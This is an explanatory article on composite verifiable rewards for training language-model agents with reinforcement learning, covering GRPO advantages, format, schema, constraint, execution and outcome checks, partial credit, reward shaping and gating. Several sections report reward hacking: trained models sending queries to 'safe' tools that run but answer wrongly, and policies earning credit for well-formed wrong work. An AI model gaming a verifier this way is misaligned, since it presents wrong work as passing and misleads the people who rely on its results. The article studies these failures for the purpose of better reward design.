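# Composite verifiable rewards for training language-model agents: passing the checks and being correct

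## What is a composite verifiable reward, and what can it miss?

A composite verifiable reward is a single score that a program calculates from several checks on a language model's attempt at a task. Developers use such rewards to train language-model agents, which write text and also call tools, for example to search a database, send a message or place an order. One check may test whether a parser can read the model's output, another whether the tool it called exists, and another whether an order stays within a budget. The reward is called verifiable because a program can settle each check without asking a person. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so the method works only as well as the score tracks correctness. Each check covers only part of the task, so a model can earn much or all of the reward for work that is wrong.

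### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. The older method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate worked examples, which are hard to get for agents. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers build agents, argues that writing out every step of a long task is prohibitively expensive and often infeasible. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score attempts at them.

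The running example is a task from a purchasing department. An agent must order 40 units of a given part from an approved supplier, for delivery by Friday, within a budget of $5,000. It has tools for looking up suppliers and prices, and one for placing an order.

The model being trained is called the policy because, in training, it serves as a rule for choosing outputs and actions. The policy attempts the purchasing task several times, and the attempts differ because a language model draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. One complete attempt, including the tool calls and their results, is called a rollout. A program called the verifier, which sometimes contains a model of its own, scores each rollout, and that score is the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the text of high-scoring rollouts more probable and the text of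 low-scoring ones less probable. The loop repeats with other tasks and the slightly altered policy.

A program does the scoring because training produces more answers than human markers could score. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a reasoning model on 32 questions per step, with 16 attempts at each, for 10,400 steps, which comes to more than five million scored answers. The policy receives only the scores, but Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that repeated feedback from the reward is enough for a policy to find the verifier's weaknesses, even without access to the source code.

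### From reward models to programs

Before developers used programs to score outputs, they usually used a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function gave a score of 10 to a correct output and 0 to any other. They applied it to about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with a constraint that a small program could test. Their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and its score on a test of instruction-following rose from 81.1 to 82.4.

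A few months later, DeepSeek-AI took the method much further, using a reward with two parts. An accuracy reward checked the final answer, by comparing it with the known solution in mathematics or by running test cases in programming. A format reward checked whether the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. The two had equal weight, making this an early and very simple composite. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had observed that models tend to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

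A verifier, even one that only compares two numbers, is software that can fail in its own ways, and training treats its mistaken rewards the same as its correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists three attractions of RLVR: the reward is cheap, it needs no human annotation, and many researchers assumed it would be hard to game, an assumption Gupta and Joshi do not share.

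### How a score becomes an update

The arithmetic of the update shows how directly this happens. Lambert and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO, which needs an extra network to estimate how well the policy can be expected to do. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed that network. In their method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, the standard of comparison for a rollout is the set of other rollouts for the same task. If the policy makes n attempts and the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of attempt i is

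Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the policy attempts the purchasing task four times, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct order and 0 for anything else. If one attempt succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation (dividing by four) of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. If two attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

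In this basic version, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the successful agent looked up the same supplier three times before ordering, training reinforces the two useless lookups along with the order. The full training objective also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither affects whether the reward was right.

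GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which enlarges the advantage where rewards vary little, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. When the verifier accepts exactly one rollout in a group of n, that rollout's advantage is the square root of n − 1. This is 1.73 in a group of four, 3.87 in a group of 16, and 7.94 in a group of 64, the size that Shao and colleagues used. A lone accepted rollout is therefore strongly reinforced, even if the verifier accepted it by mistake. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

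The other property is that a group with identical rewards has no influence on the policy. If all four orders fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all four succeed.

### Why tool use brought in more checks

Groups in which every attempt fails become a serious problem as tasks get longer. Sang and colleagues describe early tool use as a single structured request in answer to a single question. Agents now make chains of calls in which each depends on the one before. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather at the destination of their next flight. The agent must find the flight, read off the destination and then request the forecast, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong.

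Kulkarni and colleagues measured how poorly a simple reward works for training agents on tasks that need several tool calls. They built a benchmark of 1,710 queries over 163 working tools, sorted by the length of the longest chain of calls each query required. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward that checked only the format and the final answer. The trained model reached 94.38% accuracy on queries that needed one call and 1.25% on queries that needed two, and it solved none that needed four or more. These results come from one small model on their own benchmark, so accuracy may collapse at a different chain length for other models. But they offer a general explanation, which is that a reward that treats every failure alike cannot distinguish an agent that got the first call right and the second wrong from one that produced gibberish.

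More checks help distinguish such failures, so rewards for tool use have gained components. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), the reward has terms for format, tool-call correctness and output length. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes training on office software tasks, such as creating a ticket for a piece of work. Its reward runs from 0 to 1 and includes a small bonus for each argument that matches the expected value, with deductions for duplicate tickets, missing tickets and invented tool names.

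### The five kinds of check

Researchers divide and label these components in different ways, but most are one of five kinds: format, schema, constraint, execution and outcome. A verifier usually runs them in roughly that order, because the later ones need something the earlier ones supply.

Here is a call that carries out the purchasing task correctly. S-04 is a supplier on the approved list, P-117 is the part, and 9 October 2026 is the Friday in question.

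```json
{
  "tool": "create_order",
  "arguments": {
    "part_id": "P-117",
    "quantity": 40,
    "supplier_id": "S-04",
    "unit_price": 100.00,
    "delivery_date": "2026-10-09"
  }
}
```

A format check tests whether the output has the required tags, fields or layout, and whether a parser can read it. The call above passes because it is valid JSON, a common notation for structured data. In Kulkarni and colleagues' reward, failing this check sets all later components to zero, since a program cannot use a call it cannot parse.

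The schema check comes next. A tool's schema is its published description, which gives its name, its parameters and the type of value each parameter takes. The check tests whether the call names a real tool and supplies the declared parameters in the declared types. The tool name has to be checked first because it determines which schema applies, so Kulkarni and colleagues give no schema credit if any tool name is invalid. For wrong parameters or types, they only deduct a quarter of a point per mismatch.

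A constraint check tests whether a stated rule holds. The purchasing task has three rules: the supplier must be on the approved list, delivery must come by Friday, and the total must not exceed $5,000. A verifier can test all three from the call's arguments before anything runs, by looking up S-04, reading the date and multiplying 40 by $100. Other rules concern results, such as a limit on the length of a finished report, and the verifier can check those only at the end. Constraints come from the user, the employer or the law, whereas a schema belongs to the tool. *ToolRLA* (2026) accordingly has a separate compliance term, which subtracts 10 points from any rollout that breaks a rule, however good it is otherwise. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) makes the same separation outside training, instructing a language model that acts as the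 verifier to judge rate limits, access permissions and business rules separately from the validity of the call.

The execution check tests whether the tool calls ran without errors. Kulkarni and colleagues fail the whole chain if any call produces an error, arguing that a failure at one step invalidates every later call that depends on its result. For the order above, the check passes if the ordering system accepts the request and returns an order number.

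The last check is the outcome check, which compares the final answer or the final state of the environment with what the task required. In mathematics, it compares the model's answer with a reference answer. For an agent that acts on other systems, the verifier may inspect those systems afterwards, or it may compare the agent's calls with a stored solution, as in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*. In the purchasing task, the verifier checks that the ordering system contains one new order for the right part, in the right quantity and on the agreed terms.

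| Check | What the verifier tests | Result for the call above |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The output parses as one JSON object | It parses |
| Schema | The tool exists; all parameters are present, with the right types | `create_order` exists; all five parameters match |
| Constraint | Approved supplier, delivery by Friday, total of at most $5,000 | S-04 is approved; delivery is on Friday; the total is $4,000 |
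| Execution | The call runs without an error | The system returns an order number |
| Outcome | The system holds one new order for 40 units of P-117 on the required terms | The order record matches |

The correct call passes every check, but wrong work can also pass the first four, and outcome checks are sometimes wrong too.

### Where the score and the truth part

The true reward is the score a rollout would get if someone judged its correctness perfectly. For the purchasing task, it is 1 if the company ends up with the order it asked for and 0 otherwise. The verifier's score is a measurable proxy for the true reward.

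Ray writes A(c) = 1 when the verifier accepts an output c, and T(c) = 1 when c is in fact correct. The gap that concerns developers is then the case

A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0

in which the verifier accepts the work and the work is wrong. This is a false positive. Ray calls it silent, and the word fits, since the training log shows the same 1 that a correct rollout would have earned. The opposite error, A(c) = 0 and T(c) = 1, is a false negative: the verifier rejects correct work, as when a program that compares strings of characters marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2". False negatives waste good attempts and can push the policy away from valid solutions. False positives are the more dangerous of the two for training, in Ray's view, because they mark out regions where the policy can collect a high reward without solving the task.

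Researchers report both errors as rates, and the denominators are easy to misread. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts, not the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. Suppose a policy early in training produces 100 rollouts, of which 10 are right. A verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% and no false negatives accepts the 10 right rollouts and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Nearly half of the 19 rollouts that training then reinforces are wrong, although the verifier classified 91 of the 100 correctly.

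A composite reward can give a rollout part of the score, which blurs the line between accepting and rejecting it. If four wrong orders score 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the GRPO formula gives the first an advantage of +1.73, the same as it gave the single correct order earlier. Designers often want this, since the best of four failures may be a step towards success. But it also means that training reinforces a wrong rollout that outscores the others in its group, even if it doesn't get full marks.

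People have to define the true reward, and they can rarely observe it directly. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false positive if the designer meant to reward sound reasoning, but a success if only the answer mattered. The designer of the purchasing task faces a similar choice, since an agent might pick S-04 without consulting the list of approved suppliers and happen to be right. In experiments, researchers usually use a stricter verifier in place of perfect judgement. Ray does so, and cautions that a strict verifier that makes no errors on the cases he generated may still make errors on others.

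Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's verifier score rises during training while its true reward stalls or falls. This can happen without any deliberate cheating. Some rollouts exploit a gap in the verifier by accident and outscore the others in their group, and the update makes them more frequent. Kulkarni and colleagues saw this with their own reward, which combined four checks. When the final answer carried too little weight, their model learned to produce calls that parsed, fit the schema and ran without error, but training stalled with the answers still wrong.

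## Why reward partial steps as well as the final outcome?

A reward for the final outcome alone gives no credit for valid calls that end in a wrong answer. It also gives the policy nothing to learn from when every attempt at a task fails, as may happen early in training on long tasks. Designers therefore add partial rewards, for instance for a call that fits its schema, so that better failures score higher than worse ones. However, the policy can then earn some reward without completing the task.

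### When every attempt fails

When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. If a policy succeeds at a task with probability p, all n rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In a group of eight, this happens 43% of the time when p is 10%, 92% when p is 1%, and 99% when p is 0.1%. Researchers call a reward sparse when almost every rollout earns zero.

The success rate p falls quickly as tasks get longer. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right half the time completes a one-step task in 50% of attempts and a six-step task in 1.6%. Larger groups only partly make up for this. When p is 0.1%, a group of 64 attempts still contains no success 94% of the time.

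Kulkarni and colleagues faced this problem on DepthBench, their benchmark of queries sorted by how many chained calls each one needs. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 48.54% of the one-call queries correctly and none that needed two or more. The same untrained model answered 72.12% of the two-call queries when the prompt included three worked examples, so it had some ability to chain calls. Without the examples, however, a reward for format and final answer could reinforce successful single calls but had almost no successful chains to reinforce.

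### How TIER gives partial credit

Kulkarni and colleagues' own reward, TIER, adds four scores, which the verifier calculates once for the whole sequence of calls:

R = R_format + R_schema + R_execution + R_answer

The format score is 1 if a parser can read the sequence and 0 if not. The schema score runs from 0 to 3, with up to one point each for valid tool names, correct parameters and correct types. A single invalid tool name reduces the whole schema score to zero. The parameter and type points each start at 1 and lose 0.25 for every mismatch across all the calls, down to a minimum of zero. Kulkarni and colleagues chose 0.25 because a much larger penalty would give a nearly correct call no credit, while a much smaller one would make a single mistake negligible.

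The execution score is 1 if every call runs and 0 otherwise, so a chain that breaks halfway gets no execution credit for the calls that worked. The answer score is 5 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The maximum total is 10, which Kulkarni and colleagues rescale to 1 for training.

Applied to the purchasing task, the rules give these scores:

| Attempt | Format | Schema | Execution | Answer | Total |
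|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that no parser can read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call to `buy_part`, a tool that does not exist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `create_order` with the quantity as the text "forty", which the system rejects | 1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Valid order for the wrong part | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct order | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A reward only for correct orders would give all four failures zero. If those four made up a GRPO group, TIER would give them advantages of −1.21, −0.71, +0.65 and +1.27, in the order of the table. Training would then move the policy towards calls that parse, name real tools and run.

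It would also make the order for the wrong part more likely, although that is arguably the worst of the four attempts for the company, because nothing was bought in the other three. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that TIER assumes trial runs are cheap, repeatable and safe. A wrong order in a simulated system is a near miss that is useful for training, but in a live system somebody has to return the parts.

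Kulkarni and colleagues made half of the ten points depend on the answer, to prevent the reward hacking they saw when the answer carried less weight. Their experience suggests that this weight can be too low, but they set the weights by preliminary tuning and did not study alternatives systematically, so we don't know how low is too low.

### Results on DepthBench

To test the components, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards, keeping the training algorithm and the number of attempts fixed. They used 944 queries for training and 766 for testing, and none of the tools in the test queries appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of calls in the longest chain. The last row shows the untrained model given three worked examples in its prompt.

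| Reward used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, execution and answer | 87.29 | 12.63 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, schema and answer | 95.21 | 14.74 | 20.00 | 22.22 | 0 | 0 |
| All four (TIER) | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100.00 | 93.33 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| None (examples in the prompt) | 85.25 | 72.12 | 59.55 | 69.57 | 57.50 | 50.25 |

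With the full reward, the model scored at least 90% at every depth. Adding only the execution score or only the schema score helped somewhat on chains of two to four calls and not at all on longer ones. The components were therefore not interchangeable, and their effects were not additive.

Adding the execution score without the schema score reduced overall accuracy from 66.15% to 63.58%. Kulkarni and colleagues read the training logs and found that the model had learned to send most queries to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, earning the execution score while answering wrongly. They argue that the schema score prevents this by helping the model discriminate between calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because a well-formed call to a safe tool also passes the schema check. The schema score may also give partial credit for nearly correct calls to harder tools, making the model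 less likely to abandon those tools before it learns to use them.

The last row of the table shows that three examples in the prompt gave an overall accuracy of 79.56%, well above the 66.15% that the model reached after training with rewards for format and answer alone. Whether reinforcement learning was worth doing therefore depended on the choice of reward.

TIER's advantage was much smaller outside DepthBench. On version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test with other tools, the model scored 68.92% after training with TIER, 66.30% after training on format and answer, and 64.31% with no training. DepthBench uses synthetic tools that always behave the same way, and about half of its queries need several calls. Its results clearly show that partial credit can make training work on long chains of calls when it would otherwise fail, but they don't reliably indicate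 how much an agent would gain on ordinary work.

### Comparing calls with a stored solution

Partial credit can also come from a reference trajectory, a stored sequence of calls known to solve the task. The verifier compares the agent's calls with the stored ones and gives credit for each match. Kulkarni and colleagues tested one such reward, ToolRL, which Qian and colleagues published in 2025.

Partial steps are hard to score against a stored solution because many tasks have more than one correct solution. A user might ask for Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2. An agent can find the restaurants, then filter them by cuisine and rating in either order and get the same list. If the stored solution filters by cuisine first, an agent that filters by rating first loses credit for correct work. Three independent filters can be applied in six orders and four in 24, so a single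 stored solution covers a smaller share of the correct ones as filters are added.

GRPO can turn this lost credit into a penalty. When other rollouts in the group follow the stored order more closely, the correct rollout with the unusual order scores below the group's mean and gets a negative advantage. Training then makes a valid solution less likely. TIER avoids this because its verifier uses only the tool schemas, the results of running the calls and the expected answer. With TIER, developers also don't have to write new reference trajectories when they change a tool.

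On DepthBench, the model trained with ToolRL scored 90.00% on single calls, 14.74% on chains of two, 24.44% on chains of four, and zero on chains of five and six. On BFCL it scored 37.27%, far below the untrained model. Part of this drop came from queries that none of the available tools could answer. The untrained model correctly declined 79.08% of them, and the trained model declined 0.81%. Penalizing valid alternative solutions does not obviously explain that collapse. The argument about alternative solutions holds regardless of these figures, but the size of the gap needs independent confirmation because the designers of a competing reward ran the comparison.

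A verifier can also use a stored solution more loosely. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward whose coverage term measures the share of stored steps that the agent completed. The term enforces order only where one step depends on another, so the agent can apply independent filters in any sequence. A call matches a stored step if it names the same tool and includes the same argument names, so an agent that uses a different but equivalent tool still loses credit.

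### Partial credit that invites extra calls

Coverage is one of five terms in Abdelaziz and colleagues' reward, which has no term for the final answer:

R = 0.5 validity + 0.5 coverage + 0.15 efficiency + 0.2 tool names + 0.1 argument values

The validity term gives each call a third of a point for a real tool name, a third for the required parameters with compatible types, and a third for running without an error, then averages over the calls. In pilot runs, it reached its ceiling well before the model reliably chose the right tools. At that point it no longer guided training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and a validity score that every rollout shares cancels out. Coverage was still too sparse to guide training in its place, so Abdelaziz and colleagues added the term for tool names, which measures the share of the agent's calls that use a tool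 from the stored solution.

The remaining terms correct weaknesses in coverage. Coverage ignores the values of arguments, so an order for 400 units would match a stored order for 40, and the term for argument values puts a small price on that mistake. Coverage also never falls when the agent makes another call. Extra calls can only raise the chance of matching a stored step, and an agent trained on coverage alone has an incentive to make many of them. The efficiency term sets a budget of one and a half times the number of calls in the stored solution, rounded up, and subtracts points beyond it:

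efficiency = −0.5 × max(0, calls − budget) / budget

If the stored solution uses four calls, the budget is six. The two spare calls leave room for legitimate exploration, such as checking a second supplier's price. An agent that makes nine calls gets −0.25, which is then multiplied by the weight of 0.15.

Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with this reward. All four improved by 3.5 to 6.8 points on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, but their gains on BFCL's multi-turn tasks ranged from 0.1 to 10.2 points. When the researchers retrained the smallest model with one part of the reward changed at a time, its BFCL score fell by 6.0 points without the tool-name term and by 6.6 points with no spare calls in the budget. But the score fell by 6.4 points when they instead changed the model that generated the training data, and they describe the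 results of that comparison as within noise. The evidence that any one term matters is therefore weaker than it looks from the individual drops.

### Partial credit for evidence and for form

Some tasks don't produce a single answer that a program can compare with a key. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate phone apps and made each agent responsible for proving that it had finished. The agent picks a few of its actions and submits them, each with the phone's immediate response, to a language model judge. The agent may also take extra actions just to get better proof, such as opening a list to show a newly recorded expense.

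The agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence and 0.8 more if the evidence shows that it completed the task. The judge examines the same evidence three times and must approve it at least twice. A formatting error loses the agent a full point, and it also loses points for submitting a large set of evidence, partly so that it cannot overwhelm the judge. Proof of failure also counts as relevant evidence. If the task is to turn off Wi-Fi, an agent that submits a screen showing the Wi-Fi still on can earn the 0.2. This partial credit rewards finding the right settings page and gives an agent that has failed a reason to show what happened.

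Qwen3-8B's success rate on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, rose from 10.14% with prompting alone to 26.81% after supervised fine-tuning and 36.23% after reinforcement learning. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the 0.2 contributed.

Other reward designs use most of their terms to check form. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained small models to diagnose where another agent had strayed from its task. Eight of the nine terms in their reward check features such as tag order, reasoning length, JSON validity and field names. For the ninth, a larger language model judges whether the content is correct and grounded in the material. El Hamraoui and colleagues added the judge because the other eight terms cannot distinguish a real diagnosis from generic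 filler in the right layout.

During training, the total reward of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.56 to 4.80 on test prompts. The judge's score, which has a weight of 1 in that total and is the only term that assessed content, rose from 0.47 to 0.66, accounting for less than 5% of the improvement. This share is small partly because the untrained model could hardly produce the required layout and so had a lot to learn about form. Still, someone who watched only the total would greatly overestimate how much the diagnoses had improved.

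Dao, Vu and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Lucy*, giving a web-search agent zero reward for a wrong answer regardless of the other reward terms. This stops rewarding well-formed failures, but it also brings back groups in which every rollout gets the same score.

### Which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged?

Reinforcement learning researchers studied this problem under the name of reward shaping long before language-model agents existed. A designer adds small rewards for progress, and the agent may find a way to collect them without reaching the goal. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in a loop, collecting them indefinitely.

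Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. They modelled a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward for each move. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The designer may assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

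F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem's converse: if an added reward does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal for the altered task is optimal for the original one.

The reason is that the added amounts cancel. Over a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted sum of all the additions is

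γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because it does not choose its starting state. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the leftover final term must not depend on the agent's actions. The usual way to ensure this is to set the potential of every final state to zero, so that the additions sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best.

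A bonus for a valid schema is not usually potential-based. Suppose a purchasing agent gets 0.2 for a valid call. With γ = 1, potential-based shaping would add 0.2 when the agent made the call and subtract it when the rollout ended. In TIER, the agent keeps the credit, so a rollout with a valid call gets a higher reward than one without, even if both are wrong.

This can change the best policy. Suppose the part is missing from the catalogue, and the agent can only get a correct order by asking the purchasing department in plain text, which works one time in ten. With a true reward of 1 for a correct order, asking is worth 0.1 on average and ordering some other part is worth nothing. With the bonus of 0.2 for a valid call, ordering the wrong part is always worth 0.2, so it becomes the better choice. The retreat to "safe" tools on DepthBench follows similar logic, because a policy that seldom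 succeeds with a difficult tool can get a higher average reward from an easy call that always runs.

However, potential-based bonuses would not solve the sparse-reward problem in these systems. GRPO here receives one total reward for each rollout, and all the rollouts in a group start from the same task. The bonuses therefore add the same amount to every total in the group, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. A bonus can separate one failed rollout from another only if its total differs between them, and such a bonus falls outside the safe class. A well-chosen potential can speed up learning in algorithms that assign credit to individual steps.

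The theorem's converse shows only that a bonus without the potential form will fail in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based terms remain the only safe additions even when the guarantee has to cover far fewer environments. On a particular task, though, another kind of bonus can be harmless. For example, on any DepthBench query that the available tools can reliably solve, only a correct answer earns TIER's full ten points, so the optimal policy still answers correctly. But the theorem compares only optimal policies, and a policy still in training can settle on well-formed wrong answers long before it finds the behaviour that would earn the other five points.

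## How are the checks combined, and what does the total favour?

Most composite rewards are a weighted sum of the scores from the separate checks. Some designers also use gates or change the weights during training, and one recent method compares rollouts on each check separately before adding the results. Under nearly all of these schemes, a correct, well-formed rollout gets the top score. The schemes differ in how they rank wrong rollouts, which matters most when a group contains no correct one.

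### Weighted sums

With m checks that give scores r₁ to rₘ, the verifier calculates

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

TIER is essentially a sum of this kind, and a rollout that is well formed and runs without errors but gives the wrong answer earns 0.5 out of 1. Whether training reinforces that rollout depends on the other rollouts in its group, as the GRPO formula shows for four attempts at one task:

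| Rewards in the group | Advantage of a correct rollout (1) | Advantage of a well-formed wrong rollout (0.5) | Advantage of an unparseable rollout (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | none in group | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 | none in group |

With these weights, a well-formed wrong rollout gets a positive advantage whenever more rollouts in the group score zero than are correct. Partial credit therefore favours wrong work most when no rollout in the group is correct, which is also when designers most want it to have an effect.

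Giving the answer more weight has no effect in a group without a correct rollout. Every answer score in that group is zero, so the answer term adds nothing to the advantages. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the remaining scores. If a well-formed failure earned 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first group in the table would score 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

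Putting more weight on the answer, as TIER does, helps only when a group already contains a correct rollout. In such a group, a well-formed failure that scores 0.1 gets a positive advantage only if rollouts scoring zero outnumber correct ones by more than nine to one.

### Gates

A gate makes one score count only if another check has passed. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) uses one in ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks. The agent works in the software a company uses to track stock, orders and suppliers. It can earn 25 points for meeting the task's constraints, 60 for optimality (mostly spending as little as possible) and 15 for traceability (linking new records to the transactions they serve). If it breaks any explicit constraint, it keeps a partial constraint score and loses the other 75 points. A few structural violations reduce the whole score to zero.

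The gate is useful because breaking a rule is often the easiest way to save money. Suppose an agent in the purchasing task orders from a cheap supplier that is not on the approved list, but meets the deadline and the budget. If the three constraints count equally, it keeps about 17 of the 25 constraint points. A plain sum could add 75 points for the low price and tidy records, for a total of about 92, whereas the gate withholds those points and leaves the total at about 17.

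A plan that meets every constraint and leaves proper records still earns 40 points out of 100, even if it is too expensive to get any credit for optimality. The partial constraint score also ranks failed plans. The models that Rana and Ivanov tested met all the constraints in only 25.9% of trials, so in about three-quarters of trials the agent could earn only partial constraint credit. In a GRPO group made up of such trials, a plan that broke fewer constraints would get a positive advantage however wasteful it was.

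*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts the gate on the tool's name. Its verifier compares the agent's calls with stored ones and gives 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 more if the argument names match exactly, and another 0.3 if the values match too. A call to the wrong tool scores nothing. Suppose the purchasing agent calls `create_quote`, which only requests a price, with the five arguments meant for `create_order`. Without the gate, this call would score 0.6 even though it doesn't place an order.

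They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with this reward, with a binary reward that gives credit only for fully correct calls, and with ToolRL's additive reward. They tested the resulting models on two tool-call benchmarks, BFCL and API-Bank.

| Reward | API-Bank (%) | BFCL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 72.19 | 62.87 |
| Additive | 65.33 | 60.05 |
| Binary | 64.82 | 57.38 |

These runs also used a curriculum, which uses the reward to pick training examples near the limit of the policy's ability. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained on all the examples instead, the gated reward's lead over the additive one on API-Bank shrank from 6.86 points to 2.35. ToolRL's reward also gives credit for partly matching argument names, so even the smaller difference may not come from the gate alone. The choice of weights mattered less than the choice of reward. Across seven ways of dividing the reward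 among tool name, argument names and values, API-Bank accuracy stayed between 69.32% and 72.50%.

MATCH can reward incorrect rollouts in two ways. First, it adds a small amount λ for correct tags and subtracts λ for incorrect ones, whether or not the rollout passes the gate. Suppose all four rollouts in a group name the wrong tool, and two of them have the right tags. The rewards are λ, λ, −λ and −λ, and GRPO normalises them to +1, +1, −1 and −1 however small λ is. Second, the verifier doesn't penalise calls that match nothing in the stored solution, so an agent that places the right order and three wrong ones gets the full reward.

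### A bonus only for correct answers

A stricter gate pays nothing extra unless the outcome is right. Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOGYM*, trained an agent to answer questions about long videos by searching transcripts, images and other records of them. The reward is

R = ρ(1 + 0.3e − 0.2z) − 0.3c

where ρ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The evidence score e is the share of searches that returned material matching the correct answer, and z is 1 if the agent answered without searching at all. The cost c, between 0 and 1, rises with the number of turns, blocked actions and formatting retries.

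A correct answer always outscores a wrong one, because it scores at least 0.5 and a wrong answer scores at most zero. The agent gets no evidence bonus for finding useful material if it then answers wrongly. But the cost term isn't gated on correctness and applies to every rollout, so when all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in cost. For example, four wrong answers with costs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

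Training then favours the attempt in which the agent gave up soonest, even though the question may well need more searching. The penalty for answering without a search doesn't prevent this, because it is inside the gate and applies only when the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the evidence and cost terms can separate rollouts with the same answer score. That is reasonable for correct answers, where using fewer resources is better, but a wrong answer may have used few resources only because the agent did not try.

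Multiplying the scores is another way to gate them, because it makes each term depend on all the others. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared products with sums on models of up to 3 billion parameters, with mixed results. On tool calls, a 3-billion-parameter model used the right format 88.22% of the time when trained on the product and 64.43% when trained on the sum. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, training a smaller model on the product raised its rate of correct formatting only from 37.28% to 37.95%, while training on the sum raised it to 77.46%. A product gives no credit for format unless the answer is also right, so on hard questions a model may earn credit too rarely to learn the format.

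### A rule that limits a learned score

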